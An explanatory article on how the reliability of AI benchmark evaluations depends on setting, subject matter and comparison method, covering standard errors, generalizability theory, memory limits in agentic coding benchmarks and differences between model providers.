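# How the Reliability of AI Evaluations Depends on Setting, Subject Matter and Method of Comparison

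## What it means for an evaluation to be reliable

An AI evaluation is a test run on an AI system, under particular conditions, to support a claim about that system. The claim can be small (the new version writes better Python than the old one), or it can bear on whether a company releases a model. Most evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Many systems can take the same benchmark. Readers normally see one percentage and a place in a ranking, and how far they can trust either depends on many decisions that the percentage does not show.

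### One item, from task to ranking

In an invented evaluation item, an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) has to repair a function that misreads dates in a small software project. Someone made a choice at every step described below.

1. The benchmark's makers picked this bug out of thousands of possible ones, and wrote the tests that the repaired code has to pass.
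2. Someone worded the prompt. It may or may not mention that tests exist.
3. An engineer built the harness, the software around the model that assembles its prompts, gives it tools, manages its memory and ends the session. A harness that allows twenty steps is a different test from one that allows two hundred.
4. The harness sends the prompt to a model on some provider's servers. The evaluator chose the provider, the model version, the amount of reasoning and the temperature, a setting for how much chance enters into each next word. The provider chose how much text the model accepts at once, and perhaps stored the model's weights at lower precision to save money (quantisation).
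5. The agent works inside an execution environment: a container with files, memory and possibly a network connection. Someone set the memory limit and opened or closed the network.
6. The agent stops, and the evaluator takes the files as they now stand for its answer. Someone decided how many attempts it gets.
7. A scorer runs the tests and records 1 or 0. For an essay the scorer might be a second language model with a marking scheme, and then someone chose that model and wrote the scheme.
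8. The evaluator averages. Suppose the agent repairs this bug in half of its attempts, independently each time. Over five attempts the plain average is 50%. A rule that gives credit for at least one success gives 97%, and a rule that demands five out of five gives 3%.
9. Someone sets the average beside another number, which may come from a rival model in the same harness, a rival in its own favourite harness, or a group of human programmers.

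Some of these choices are hard to see from outside. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, warns that the same underlying model may have materially different capabilities depending on the provider. Software bugs or a wrongly configured chat template can also degrade a model in ways that barely show in an average score. The guidance recommends running a few items first, comparing the results with published scores and investigating any large gap.

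Holding every choice constant across systems is not always right. NAAIMES asks for identical scoring, but does not apply the same rule to prompts and settings. If the aim is to measure the most each model can do, using the same prompt for both may look fair, but a prompt that works well for one and poorly for the other will underestimate the second.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result, or ranks systems in the same order, when conditions that should not matter change. Validity is the extent to which the evidence supports a particular interpretation of the score. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, illustrates the difference with a thermometer whose readings are consistent but wrong because they are always two degrees too high.

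A test can fail in the same way. Suppose that in a 100-question multiple-choice test of medical knowledge, the correct option happens to be the longest one 90 times. A program that always picks the longest option scores 90%, and it will score 90% again on another day, on another machine, or with the options in a different order. Anyone who takes this score as a measure of medical knowledge is mistaken, and no number of reruns will reveal the mistake, though rewriting the options to equal length would.

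A procedure can be too noisy for one run to mean much and still be informative when averaged over fifty runs. Stanford AIMS Lab argues that a procedure which gives a different result every time cannot be measuring anything about the model. That is true if the results are pure noise, but otherwise it depends on whether "the evaluation" means one run or the average of many.

### Random and systematic error

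An agent given the date repair twice may succeed once and fail once. This is random error, which is variation between runs of the same setup. Language models produce it by design, since they normally choose each next word partly by chance. Setting the temperature to zero removes this element of chance, but some variation can remain because, as NAAIMES notes, the way a provider batches requests can also change the output.

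Systematic error shifts every run under one setup. If the harness stops the agent after twenty steps and the repair takes thirty, the agent fails today and on the hundredth rerun. The reruns agree perfectly, and the score is still too low as a measure of what the model can do. Roughly,

observed score = the score the claim is about + the shift from the setup + chance.

Averaging over reruns wears down the last term and leaves the middle one alone.

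For the chance term there is a short formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. If a model answers a share *s* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n* ).

A single right-or-wrong answer has variance *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the model's score as a proportion. Averaging *n* answers divides the variance by *n*, and the square root of the result is the standard error (SE), which is on the same scale as the score. A 95% confidence interval is *s* ± 1.96 × SE. In Miller's invented example, a model scores 65.5% on the 5,000 questions of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The standard error is 0.7 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 64.2% to 66.8%.

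Scores on small benchmarks are much less precise. HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, has 164 items, so a model scoring 50% has a standard error of about 4 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that two such models must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant at the usual 5% level, if the analyst compares only their averages. Comparing them question by question lowers this to about 8 points, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and the shared difficulty cancels. Also averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. Neither method requires new questions, yet leaderboards seldom use them.

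The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which they often are not. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a benchmark of school mathematics in many languages, are translations of 250 problems. When Miller accounted for this in real results from Anthropic models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it tripled.

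Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get a steadier score. For example, if a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions of a true-or-false test, the variance of the score on a single question at normal temperature is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from chance in answering. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong if its chance was below. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it now comes from differences between questions, which rerunning the test cannot reduce.

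These corrections change which conclusions a ranking supports. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, re-analyses one public leaderboard and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models are not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The fraction may differ on other leaderboards.

All of this concerns chance error. A larger benchmark does not reduce systematic error and can make its effects worse. Suppose that switching from one sensible prompt to another shifts a model's score with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 100 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error from the formula is 5 points, so the prompt adds little uncertainty, and the 95% interval contains the average score over sensible prompts about 93% of the time. With 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to half a point and the interval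 is only about 2 points wide. Another prompt could easily have moved the score by that much or more, so the interval contains the average only about 37% of the time.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) finds the same pattern in simulations that use error sizes estimated from real data. In his applications to safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than those that account for the choice of prompt and judge. His correction addresses only reliability. Checking validity, meaning whether a judge's verdicts are right, requires outside evidence such as human labels.

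Whether an error is systematic or random depends partly on the evaluation's design. If an evaluator uses one prompt throughout, its wording introduces a systematic shift of unknown size. Drawing prompts at random from twenty wordings turns that shift into random error, which averaging can reduce and generalizability theory can separate into its components.

### Reliable for which systems, conditions and claim

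The sentence "this benchmark is reliable" is therefore incomplete, in the way that "this ladder is long enough" is incomplete.

A benchmark's reliability depends on the systems it is used to test. In the standard model of test-taking that Stanford AIMS Lab uses, a question that a system answers correctly with probability *P* contributes *P*(1 − *P*) to the information about that system's ability. This is 0.25 at *P* = 0.5 and about 0.01 at *P* = 0.99. A benchmark would therefore need about twenty-five times as many questions of the same kind to measure a system that gets 99% of them right as precisely as one that gets half of them right. Its overall reliability can look excellent even when it barely distinguishes the strongest systems, which are usually the ones people want to compare.

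An evaluation's reliability depends on the conditions under which it is run. Ten matching reruns on one provider's servers show that the score is stable there, but not whether it would be stable on another provider's servers.

An evaluation's reliability also depends on the claim it is used to support. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The second has wider confidence intervals because it must allow for chance in which questions the benchmark includes. In a comparison of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs differed significantly on the first measure but not on the second. The same data can therefore support the claim that model A beat model B on this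 test without supporting the claim that A is better at questions like these, which is the claim most leaderboard readers are interested in.

The same difficulty arises in the theory of knowledge. Process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman defended in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, reply with the case of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. The particular chain of events that produced his belief happened only once, so it has no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and this chain belongs to endlessly many types, including forming beliefs by sight (fairly reliable), recognising maples by their characteristic look (much more reliable), and naming the species of a tree behind a solid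 obstruction (generally unreliable, though here the obstruction is a window pane). Conee and Feldman call reliabilism "radically incomplete" until it has a principled rule for picking the relevant type. Narrowing the type until it contains only this event does not help, because its success rate is then either 0% or 100%. The overview on PhilArchive traces the earliest statement of the problem to Goldman's 1979 paper and regards no solution as settled. Michael Bishop has argued that every theory of justification faces the problem, but Conee (2013) denies this in *The specificity of the generality problem*. A single evaluation run also belongs to many types. It is a run of this model, of this model in this harness, and of this model in this harness at this provider on this day. Evaluators can handle the problem more easily than reliabilists, because they can declare which type their claim is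 about and then vary whatever that type leaves open.

### The reliability of an agent

People also call agents reliable, but in a different sense. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) cites an international standard that defines reliability as an item's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and "under given conditions". Reliability in this sense is a property of the product, and an evaluation can measure it well or badly.

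Consider two agents that each attempt ten tasks five times and succeed in 60% of attempts. The first solves the same six tasks every time, while the second solves every task three times out of five. Their accuracy is identical, but a company could deploy the first on only the six tasks it solves, whereas the second sometimes fails on every task and so has no safe subset. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) captures this difference by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the success rate on each task. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.04.

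This is one of twelve metrics, which the Princeton group sorts into four categories. Consistency measures whether repeated runs have similar outcomes, take similar steps and cost similar amounts. To measure robustness, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, then compared accuracy with that of the undisturbed runs. Predictability measures whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety combines how often an agent breaks rules, such as a requirement to refund only the correct amount, with how serious the breaches are. The group leaves safety out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare disaster.

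The study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA (general assistant tasks with web browsing and files) and τ-bench (simulated customer service). Accuracy climbed, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most models coped with failing tools, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The results come from only two benchmarks with a single harness for each, so they are better evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge than of how much they diverge in general.

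Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent good enough never to fail would be reliable, but they argue that current agents are far from that point on realistic tasks.

An evaluation of an unreliable agent can still be reliable. With enough runs, an evaluator can establish very precisely that the second agent above succeeds 60% of the time. But errors in an evaluation can look like faults in the agent. An agent that solves a task and says it is confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26 for their main results and compared these with results on the full set. Predictability was better on the 26 tasks for almost every agent.

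Across the nine steps of the date repair, the evaluation's reliability depends on three broad factors, which are setting, subject matter and method of comparison. The setting includes the machines and the provider, the harness and its budget, the form of the question, and whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Subject matter matters because tests can check a bug fix but not a legal opinion. The method of comparison includes the scoring rule, the ranking rule, and the people or other benchmarks against which results are compared.

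## Calculating reliability when several conditions vary

Miller's formula for the standard error covers only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. An evaluator with a limited budget can use generalizability theory to decide whether more questions, more harnesses or more repeat runs would improve a score's reliability most. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues gave the first comprehensive account of the theory in a 1972 book on educational and psychological tests, and Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook is the usual modern reference.

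Classical test theory splits a score into a true score and a single random error term. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025; first printed in 1992) uses a hypothetical writing test to show why a single error term is not enough. The test has three essay prompts and two raters, and its reliability is 0.74. The classical Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of a longer test, gives 0.85 for doubling the number of prompts. The correct figure is 0.82, because some of the error comes from raters ranking the same writers differently, and adding prompts does not reduce that error.

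### Systems, facets and interactions

The object of measurement is whatever the evaluator wants to tell apart. For Smith it is people, and in AI evaluation it is usually systems. "System" can mean a model or a model with a particular prompt, and the distinction can matter a lot. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) compared 42 systems: 14 models with three prompt configurations each. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, 56% of the variance between those systems came from differences between configurations of the same model.

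A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the harness or the item. In a crossed design, every system attempts every item in every harness. Crossing allows the evaluator to separate effects that would otherwise blur together. Here are invented scores for two systems in two harnesses:

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 50% | 55% |
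| System B | 54% | 52% | 53% |
| Average | 57% | 51% | 54% |

System A is 1 point above the overall average and harness X is 3 points above it. If only these two effects mattered, A would score 58% in X. It actually scores 60%, and the extra 2 points are an interaction, meaning that A benefits from X more than B does. The general advantage of X doesn't affect the ranking because it raises both systems' scores equally. The interaction puts A 6 points ahead in one harness and 2 points behind in the other.

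With items as a second facet, the model for one result is

X(shi) = μ + ν(s) + ν(h) + ν(i) + ν(sh) + ν(si) + ν(hi) + ν(shi,e).

The letters s, h and i stand for system, harness and item, μ is the overall average, and each ν is a deviation from it. The theory assumes that these deviations are uncorrelated, so their variances, called the variance components, add. The values below are invented. They are in squared percentage points, with a right answer scored as 100 and a wrong one as 0.

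| Component | What varies | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| σ²(s) | lasting differences between systems | 16 |
| σ²(h) | how easy each harness makes the test for everyone | 20 |
| σ²(i) | how hard each item is for everyone | 1,200 |
| σ²(sh) | how well particular systems suit particular harnesses | 8 |
| σ²(si) | how well particular systems do on particular items | 400 |
| σ²(hi) | how much particular harnesses help with particular items | 56 |
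| σ²(shi,e) | the three-way interaction, together with chance | 800 |

They sum to 2,500, the variance of right-or-wrong answers when half of them are right. Lasting differences between systems account for 16 of that, less than 1%, so a single item gives almost no information about which system is better. The systems' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 4 points, the square root of 16.

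An evaluator estimates the components in a preliminary experiment, the generalizability study or G study, and then uses them to plan the real evaluation. The usual arithmetic is analysis of variance. It starts from mean squares (MS), which are measures of how far averages spread, scaled up by the number of results behind them. System averages spread partly because of interactions and chance, so the evaluator subtracts those contributions:

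σ²(s) = [MS(s) − MS(sh) − MS(si) + MS(shi)] / (n_h · n_i),

where n_h and n_i are the numbers of harnesses and items. With the invented components, four harnesses and 100 items, the mean squares would on average be 9,600, 1,600, 2,400 and 800. The bracket then comes to 6,400, and dividing by 400 recovers the 16. In a small study the subtraction can even give a negative variance, which analysts usually read as zero.

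The last component has a double label because one attempt per combination cannot distinguish a genuine three-way interaction from luck. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about any interaction in a design without repeats. Running each combination several times separates interaction from luck, provided each run produces a new reply. When Anand first collected repeated gradings, the gateway that relayed the requests returned a stored copy of the first reply in 99.8% of cases, so chance variation appeared to be zero.

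Variance components can also show which choices are worth changing. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, using several prompts and seven scoring tasks. They compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils later learned, and split the squared error by model, prompt, task and transcript. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, so a school that switched models or reworded its prompt would probably see little improvement.

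### Why more items stop helping

Variance components describe one attempt at one item, but an evaluation reports an average. Averaging over several harnesses divides every component with h in its label by n_h, and averaging over several items divides every component with i in its label by n_i. When the aim is to compare systems, what remains as error is

error variance = σ²(sh)/n_h + σ²(si)/n_i + σ²(shi,e)/(n_h · n_i).

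The generalizability coefficient is then

G = σ²(s) / (σ²(s) + error variance).

Reliability is the share of the variance in the systems' average scores that reflects lasting differences between them. It ranges from 0, where the ranking is noise, to 1, where the average scores contain no error.

In the invented example, one harness and 100 items give an error variance of 8 + 4 + 8 = 20, so G = 16/36 = 0.44. With 1,000 items, the error variance falls to 8 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 9.2 and G rises modestly to 0.63. Adding more items after that helps little, because it shrinks only the second and third terms. The first stays at 8, so G approaches a limit of 16/24 = 0.67.

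The proof is general. Suppose harness X happens to suit system A and adds 2 points to its chance of success on average. That bonus is present in every item A attempts in X. The average of a thousand 2s is still 2. More items can cancel only what differs from item to item, so an interaction between the system and any other facet stays at full size until the evaluator varies that facet. For any number of harnesses the ceiling is

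σ²(s) / (σ²(s) + σ²(sh)/n_h).

The same algebra limits a benchmark that uses a single LLM judge, a ceiling that Anand has measured.

Costs explode close to the ceiling. With one harness, this example needs 450 items to reach G = 0.60, 1,950 to reach 0.65 and 4,950 to reach 0.66. Spreading the runs across harnesses is much cheaper, if one ignores the labour of setting the harnesses up. Each of the designs below uses 400 runs per system:

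| Design | Error variance | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 harness, 400 items | 11 | 0.59 |
| 2 harnesses, the same 200 items in each | 8 | 0.67 |
| 4 harnesses, the same 100 items in each | 8 | 0.67 |
| 8 harnesses, the same 50 items in each | 11 | 0.59 |
| 4 harnesses, a different 100 items in each | 5 | 0.76 |

Four harnesses with 100 items each are therefore as reliable as one harness with unlimited items. Eight harnesses are too many for this budget because each would run only 50 items, which is a small sample. A reliability of 0.80, a conventional minimum, requires about six harnesses with 200 items each, or 1,200 runs per system.

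The last row is a nested design, in which each harness has its own set of tasks and every system attempts all of them. It is more reliable because it samples 400 items instead of 100. In a similar case from Brennan, using different raters for each essay prompt raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.76. However, an evaluator cannot separate all the components using nested data. A crossed design is therefore better for the G study, which is meant to estimate those components, and the evaluator can switch to a nested design for routine testing.

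### Ordering systems and clearing a threshold

The error variance above is relative error, the error in ranking systems against one another. It leaves out σ²(h), σ²(i) and σ²(hi) because systems tested on the same items in the same harness share those effects, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from another. Wang's question-by-question comparisons are more precise for the same reason.

Nothing cancels when the evaluator compares a score with a fixed number. Suppose a company adds safeguards to any system that scores above 60% on a test of hacking skill, and means this as a statement about hacking tasks in general. An easy harness or an easy set of items can push a system over the line without any change in its skill. Absolute error therefore includes every component except σ²(s). With one harness and 100 items, the extra terms are

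σ²(h)/1 + σ²(i)/100 + σ²(hi)/100 = 20 + 12 + 0.56,

and the error variance rises from 20 to about 53. The standard error goes from 4.5 points to 7.2, so a system that scores exactly 60% has a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 74%. The coefficient for absolute claims, which Brennan calls the index of dependability, is only 0.23 here, against a G of 0.44. In Smith's writing test the two are much closer, at 0.68 and 0.74.

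The harness effect also returns when competing models run in different harnesses, as they do when each developer reports results from its own. If the harnesses were assigned at random, the error variance for comparing the underlying models would be about 41, and G would fall to 0.28. In practice the problem is worse than under random assignment, because each developer picks a harness that suits its model. An evaluator can avoid the problem by treating the model and harness together as the object of measurement. This is a good way to compare two products, but it does not show which model is better.

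### Narrow and broad claims

Whether a facet contributes error depends on the claim being made. The Council of Europe's *Generalizability Theory* treats items as fixed if the tester is interested in the specific items on the test, and as random if they stand for a much larger collection. Likewise, a company that will deploy only the harness it has already chosen can treat the harness as fixed, but a researcher who wants to know which model is better in harnesses of this general kind has to treat it as random.

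If the claim from the one-harness, 100-item evaluation concerns only that harness, σ²(sh), which is 8, counts as real difference rather than error, because a system that suits the harness unusually well really is better in it. The variance from real differences is then 16 + 8 = 24, the error variance is 4 + 8 = 12, and G = 24/36 = 0.67, compared with 0.44 for the broader claim. The runs and the total variance of 36 are the same for both claims.

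The same data are therefore more reliable for a narrower claim. Brennan's example has the same pattern. When a second investigator, Sam Jones, cares only about Smith's three essay prompts, the coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.88. But Jones can then no longer infer anything about how people would do on other prompts.

This narrowing becomes absurd if taken to its limit. If Jones fixed the raters as well, nothing would be left to vary, so the error would be zero by definition and every test would be perfectly reliable. Reliabilists face the same problem when they narrow a type of process until it contains a single event. To make an honest claim about an AI evaluation's exact items and harness, evaluators still have to treat the run as random, which requires repeating the runs and measuring how much the results differ.

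An evaluator may make the broad claim with data that support only the narrow one. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". If a study uses only one harness, its data don't show how the systems would rank in another, and σ²(s) and σ²(sh) can be estimated only as a sum. An analyst who applies the standard formulas to the one-harness example will get 0.67, and nothing in the result will show that the figure for harnesses in general is 0.44.

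Replication does not expose the error. Brennan describes testing organisations that claim their essay scoring is highly reliable because many separate analyses all found high correlations between two raters. Each analysis uses only one prompt, so it counts the interaction between writer and prompt as real skill, and averaging the analyses leaves the reliability estimate inflated. Likewise, four laboratories that each test the systems in one harness of their own could all report a G of 0.67. They would discover that their rankings disagree only by pooling their data, with the same systems in every harness. A smaller side study that runs some of the systems in at least two harnesses can also give a rough estimate of σ²(sh).

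The same question of who is making the claim arises in automated essay scoring, which began long before LLM judges. The owner of a scoring program may care only about that program and can reasonably treat it as fixed. Someone deciding whether to trust such programs has reason to ask how another program would have scored the same essays. Brennan also objects to the common practice of validating one program against a panel of human raters, because the analysis counts disagreement among the humans as error but treats the program as having none.

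### The smallest difference an evaluation can detect

G describes a whole set of systems, but readers often want to know whether one particular gap is real. Anand uses the minimum detectable difference,

MDD = 1.96 · √(2 · error variance).

Each system's score has its own error, so the gap between two scores has twice the error variance of one score. The square root of that variance is the gap's standard deviation, and chance alone produces a gap of more than 1.96 standard deviations about 5% of the time. With one harness and 100 items, the MDD is 1.96 × √40 = 12.4 points when the claim is about harnesses in general. If the true averages of the systems in the example follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, only about 3% of pairs differ by that much.

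The MDD drops to 9.6 points for the claim about this harness only. For the broad claim, it would still be 7.8 points with one harness, even if the number of items were unlimited.

If the true gap is exactly the "minimum detectable" 12.4 points, the evaluation will detect it only half the time, because the observed gap will fall below 12.4 points as often as above it. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, an evaluator needs a true gap of about 17.7 points or a better design.

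### What the coefficient cannot settle

Calculating G requires an estimate of σ²(s), and the only evidence for it is the spread of scores among the systems in the study. Suppose six systems have average scores with a variance of 36, and the error variance is known to be exactly 20. The point estimate of G is 0.44, but the usual 95% interval for the variance of the averages runs from 14 to 217, so G could be anywhere from 0 to 0.91. With 42 systems and the same variances, the range for G would still be 0.18 to 0.66. Real studies have the same problem. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used six models, and its interval for G ran from 0 to 0.88.

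The MDD is steadier because it does not depend on σ²(s). In Anand's data, the MDD's interval extended about 7% on either side of the estimate, while the interval for σ²(s) was wider than the σ²(s) estimate itself. This is a good reason to report the MDD first, but the MDD is weaker in studies with only two or three harnesses, because they provide very little evidence about σ²(sh).

The formulas also assume that the conditions in the study are a random sample of the conditions the claim covers. This is rarely true, because evaluators use the harnesses they have. Four harnesses that share most of their code will produce more similar results than four unrelated harnesses would, which makes the estimate of σ²(sh) too small and G too high. Anand found a similar pattern among LLM judges. After adjustment for how each judge used the scale, models from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much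 as models from the same family.

No formula determines which conditions belong in the collection either, and Brennan leaves that choice to the investigator. Smith might accept only college instructors with doctorates in English as raters, while someone else might want high-school teachers, and neither would be wrong. A reader interested in high-school teachers should ignore Smith's coefficient, but can know to do so only if Smith has stated which raters she had in mind.

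Finally, G depends on which systems are in the comparison. With the same harness, 100 items and error variance of 20, replacing the systems with a group of close rivals for which σ²(s) is 4 lowers G from 0.44 to 0.17. Adding obsolete models that fail most items, so that σ²(s) becomes 100, raises G to 0.83. The MDD is 12.4 points in all three cases. Anand saw the first effect in real data. When the comparison included only ten current frontier models, each in its three configurations, the systems' share of the variance on MT-Bench fell from 4.5% to 2.8%.

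## Machines, time limits and model providers

The agent that repairs the date bug runs its commands in a container on the evaluator's machine, while the model that generates them usually runs on a provider's servers. Problems with the machine or the servers can make the agent lose a point for reasons unrelated to programming.

### How a memory limit works

The software that runs containers takes two memory settings for each one, a guaranteed allocation that the machine reserves in advance and a ceiling above which the system kills the container. If an evaluator sets both to 4 GB and installing a package briefly takes 4.3 GB, the system kills the container and the scorer records a 0. With the same guarantee and a ceiling of 12 GB, the container would have kept running.

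Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes how infrastructure affected scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out at a command line. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed each task that amount and allowed it no more. Its scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability. The leaderboard used a more lenient system that let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

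Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement (1x) to no cap.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x the specification | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | no significant change (p = 0.40) |
| Uncapped | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Up to 3x, the extra resources prevented crashes but hardly affected the score, because most of the attempts that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. Beyond 3x, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Even if every attempt saved from crashing had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the gain. Anthropic attributes the gain to agents using methods that were impossible before, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

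Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software projects. Scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory, based on 227 problems with ten attempts at each. The smaller effect is unsurprising because these tasks need less memory. The difference could also be due to chance.

### When a limit changes the test

One Terminal-Bench task, bn-fit-modify, asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch using only Python's standard library, which keeps memory use well within the limit.

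A tight limit therefore rewards methods that use few resources, while a generous one also gives credit to agents that use resource-intensive tools well. Neither limit is right for every use. A company that runs agents on small, cheap machines should care about results under the tight limit, but most programmers would install the packages without hesitation. Problems arise when a leaderboard mixes results from the two. In generalizability theory, the bn-fit-modify case is an interaction between system and machine, so adding more tasks of the same kind would not remove it.

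Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the guarantee and the ceiling separately, with the ceiling high enough to absorb brief spikes but low enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of 3x met this test and removed almost two-thirds of the infrastructure errors. Other benchmarks will need other multiples. However, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two settings are equivalent, because almost any two ceilings will show no significant difference if the experiment is small enough. The calibration therefore needs enough runs to detect a difference in scores that would matter.

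Anthropic also advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps below 3 points until they know the setups match. Its scores varied by just under 2 points across the moderate settings, and it estimates that ordinary confidence intervals add another 1–2 points. Three points is a reasonable rule of thumb for Terminal-Bench, but it is probably too lenient for most published results. With 89 tasks and five attempts at each, a 95% interval is about 4 points either side of the score, not counting variation from hardware.

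### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in several of its own models, though its size varied. It thought other companies' models followed the same trend, but it had not tested them rigorously. Two later studies add evidence about other companies' models, though neither varied memory alone.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran 13 closed models from four companies on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with and without its memory and time limits. Every model scored higher without the limits. The researchers, who work at Amazon Web Services, summarise the gain as 5–10 points, but individual gains ranged from under 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.0 to almost 12 for GPT-5.2, and averaged between 5 and 6. Most of the gain came from a few tasks that repeatedly timed out under the limits.

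Removing the limits also changed the models' ranking. GPT-5.2 rose from ninth place to fifth, and the top two models swapped places. Some of that movement is surely chance, since each score is uncertain by about 4 points either way. Still, the two weakest models gained the least, which fits Anthropic's observation that extra resources don't help an agent that was never going to solve the task.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited the benchmark and found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks. In eight of those tasks, the environment was at fault. The task writers had set limits based on their own use, and some were so tight that the reference solution or the grader could hit them. The repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, gives the reference solution and the grader at least 1.5 times the resources they were observed to need. This guarantees that at least one correct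 method fits, but a heavier one may not, so the problem with bn-fit-modify can remain.

These faults can be mundane. In an earlier repair, Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, added a system utility whose absence had crashed the agent, and limited the number of processor cores visible in one task so that parallel jobs would not exhaust the memory. Buchanan and colleagues report that Z.ai found such environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

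### The clock and the crash

When an evaluation has a time limit, the score depends partly on the speed of the machines. Suppose an agent has 15 minutes and calls the model 100 times. If a busy provider takes three seconds longer to answer each call, the agent loses five minutes, a third of its time. Gupta and colleagues saw slow replies and retries use up the time limit in this way. They also found that running several tasks on one machine divides its network bandwidth, which slows the downloads that nearly every task requires.

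Such losses matter because agents often run out of time. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed attempts had hit the time limit, and that longer limits closed most of a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to count infrastructure crashes as failures. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 60 succeed, 34 fail and six crash because of the infrastructure. The score is 60% if the crashes count as failures and 63.8% if the evaluator drops them. The second score is probably too high, because crashes are more common on demanding tasks and Anthropic's data suggest that most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway.

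Evaluators differ widely in how they treat infrastructure failures. Gupta and colleagues count every failure. Buchanan and colleagues, when they analysed why agents fail, discarded infrastructure failures, which made up about 27% of the original attempts. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up software, has a sensible intermediate rule that excludes runs interrupted by a provider's failure or an infrastructure cancellation, but scores runs in which the agent itself exhausted the memory. The rule still requires a reasonable memory limit, because without headroom an evaluator can't easily tell whether the agent wasted memory or the container had too little.

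Infrastructure problems can remove whole tasks from an evaluation. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, such problems led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models. A model's score on the full set could fall anywhere within a range of 4.6 percentage points, depending on how many of the missing 23 problems it would have solved.

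### One model, many providers

Anyone with enough hardware can serve an open-weight model, because the company that trains it publishes the weights. Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond, the set of hard science questions, on several such models through different providers, four times per provider. It retried failed requests up to three times and marked any that still failed as wrong answers. Scores differed by provider for every model, though by varying amounts.

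Many of the causes had nothing to do with intelligence. Some providers refused requests because the evaluator had sent too many (a rate limit). Others returned empty or truncated answers, or enforced a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. Low limits are especially damaging for reasoning models, which write at length before answering. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, for example, needed more than 32,000 tokens (word fragments) for this test. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, did not correctly pass the requested reasoning effort to Amazon Bedrock, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

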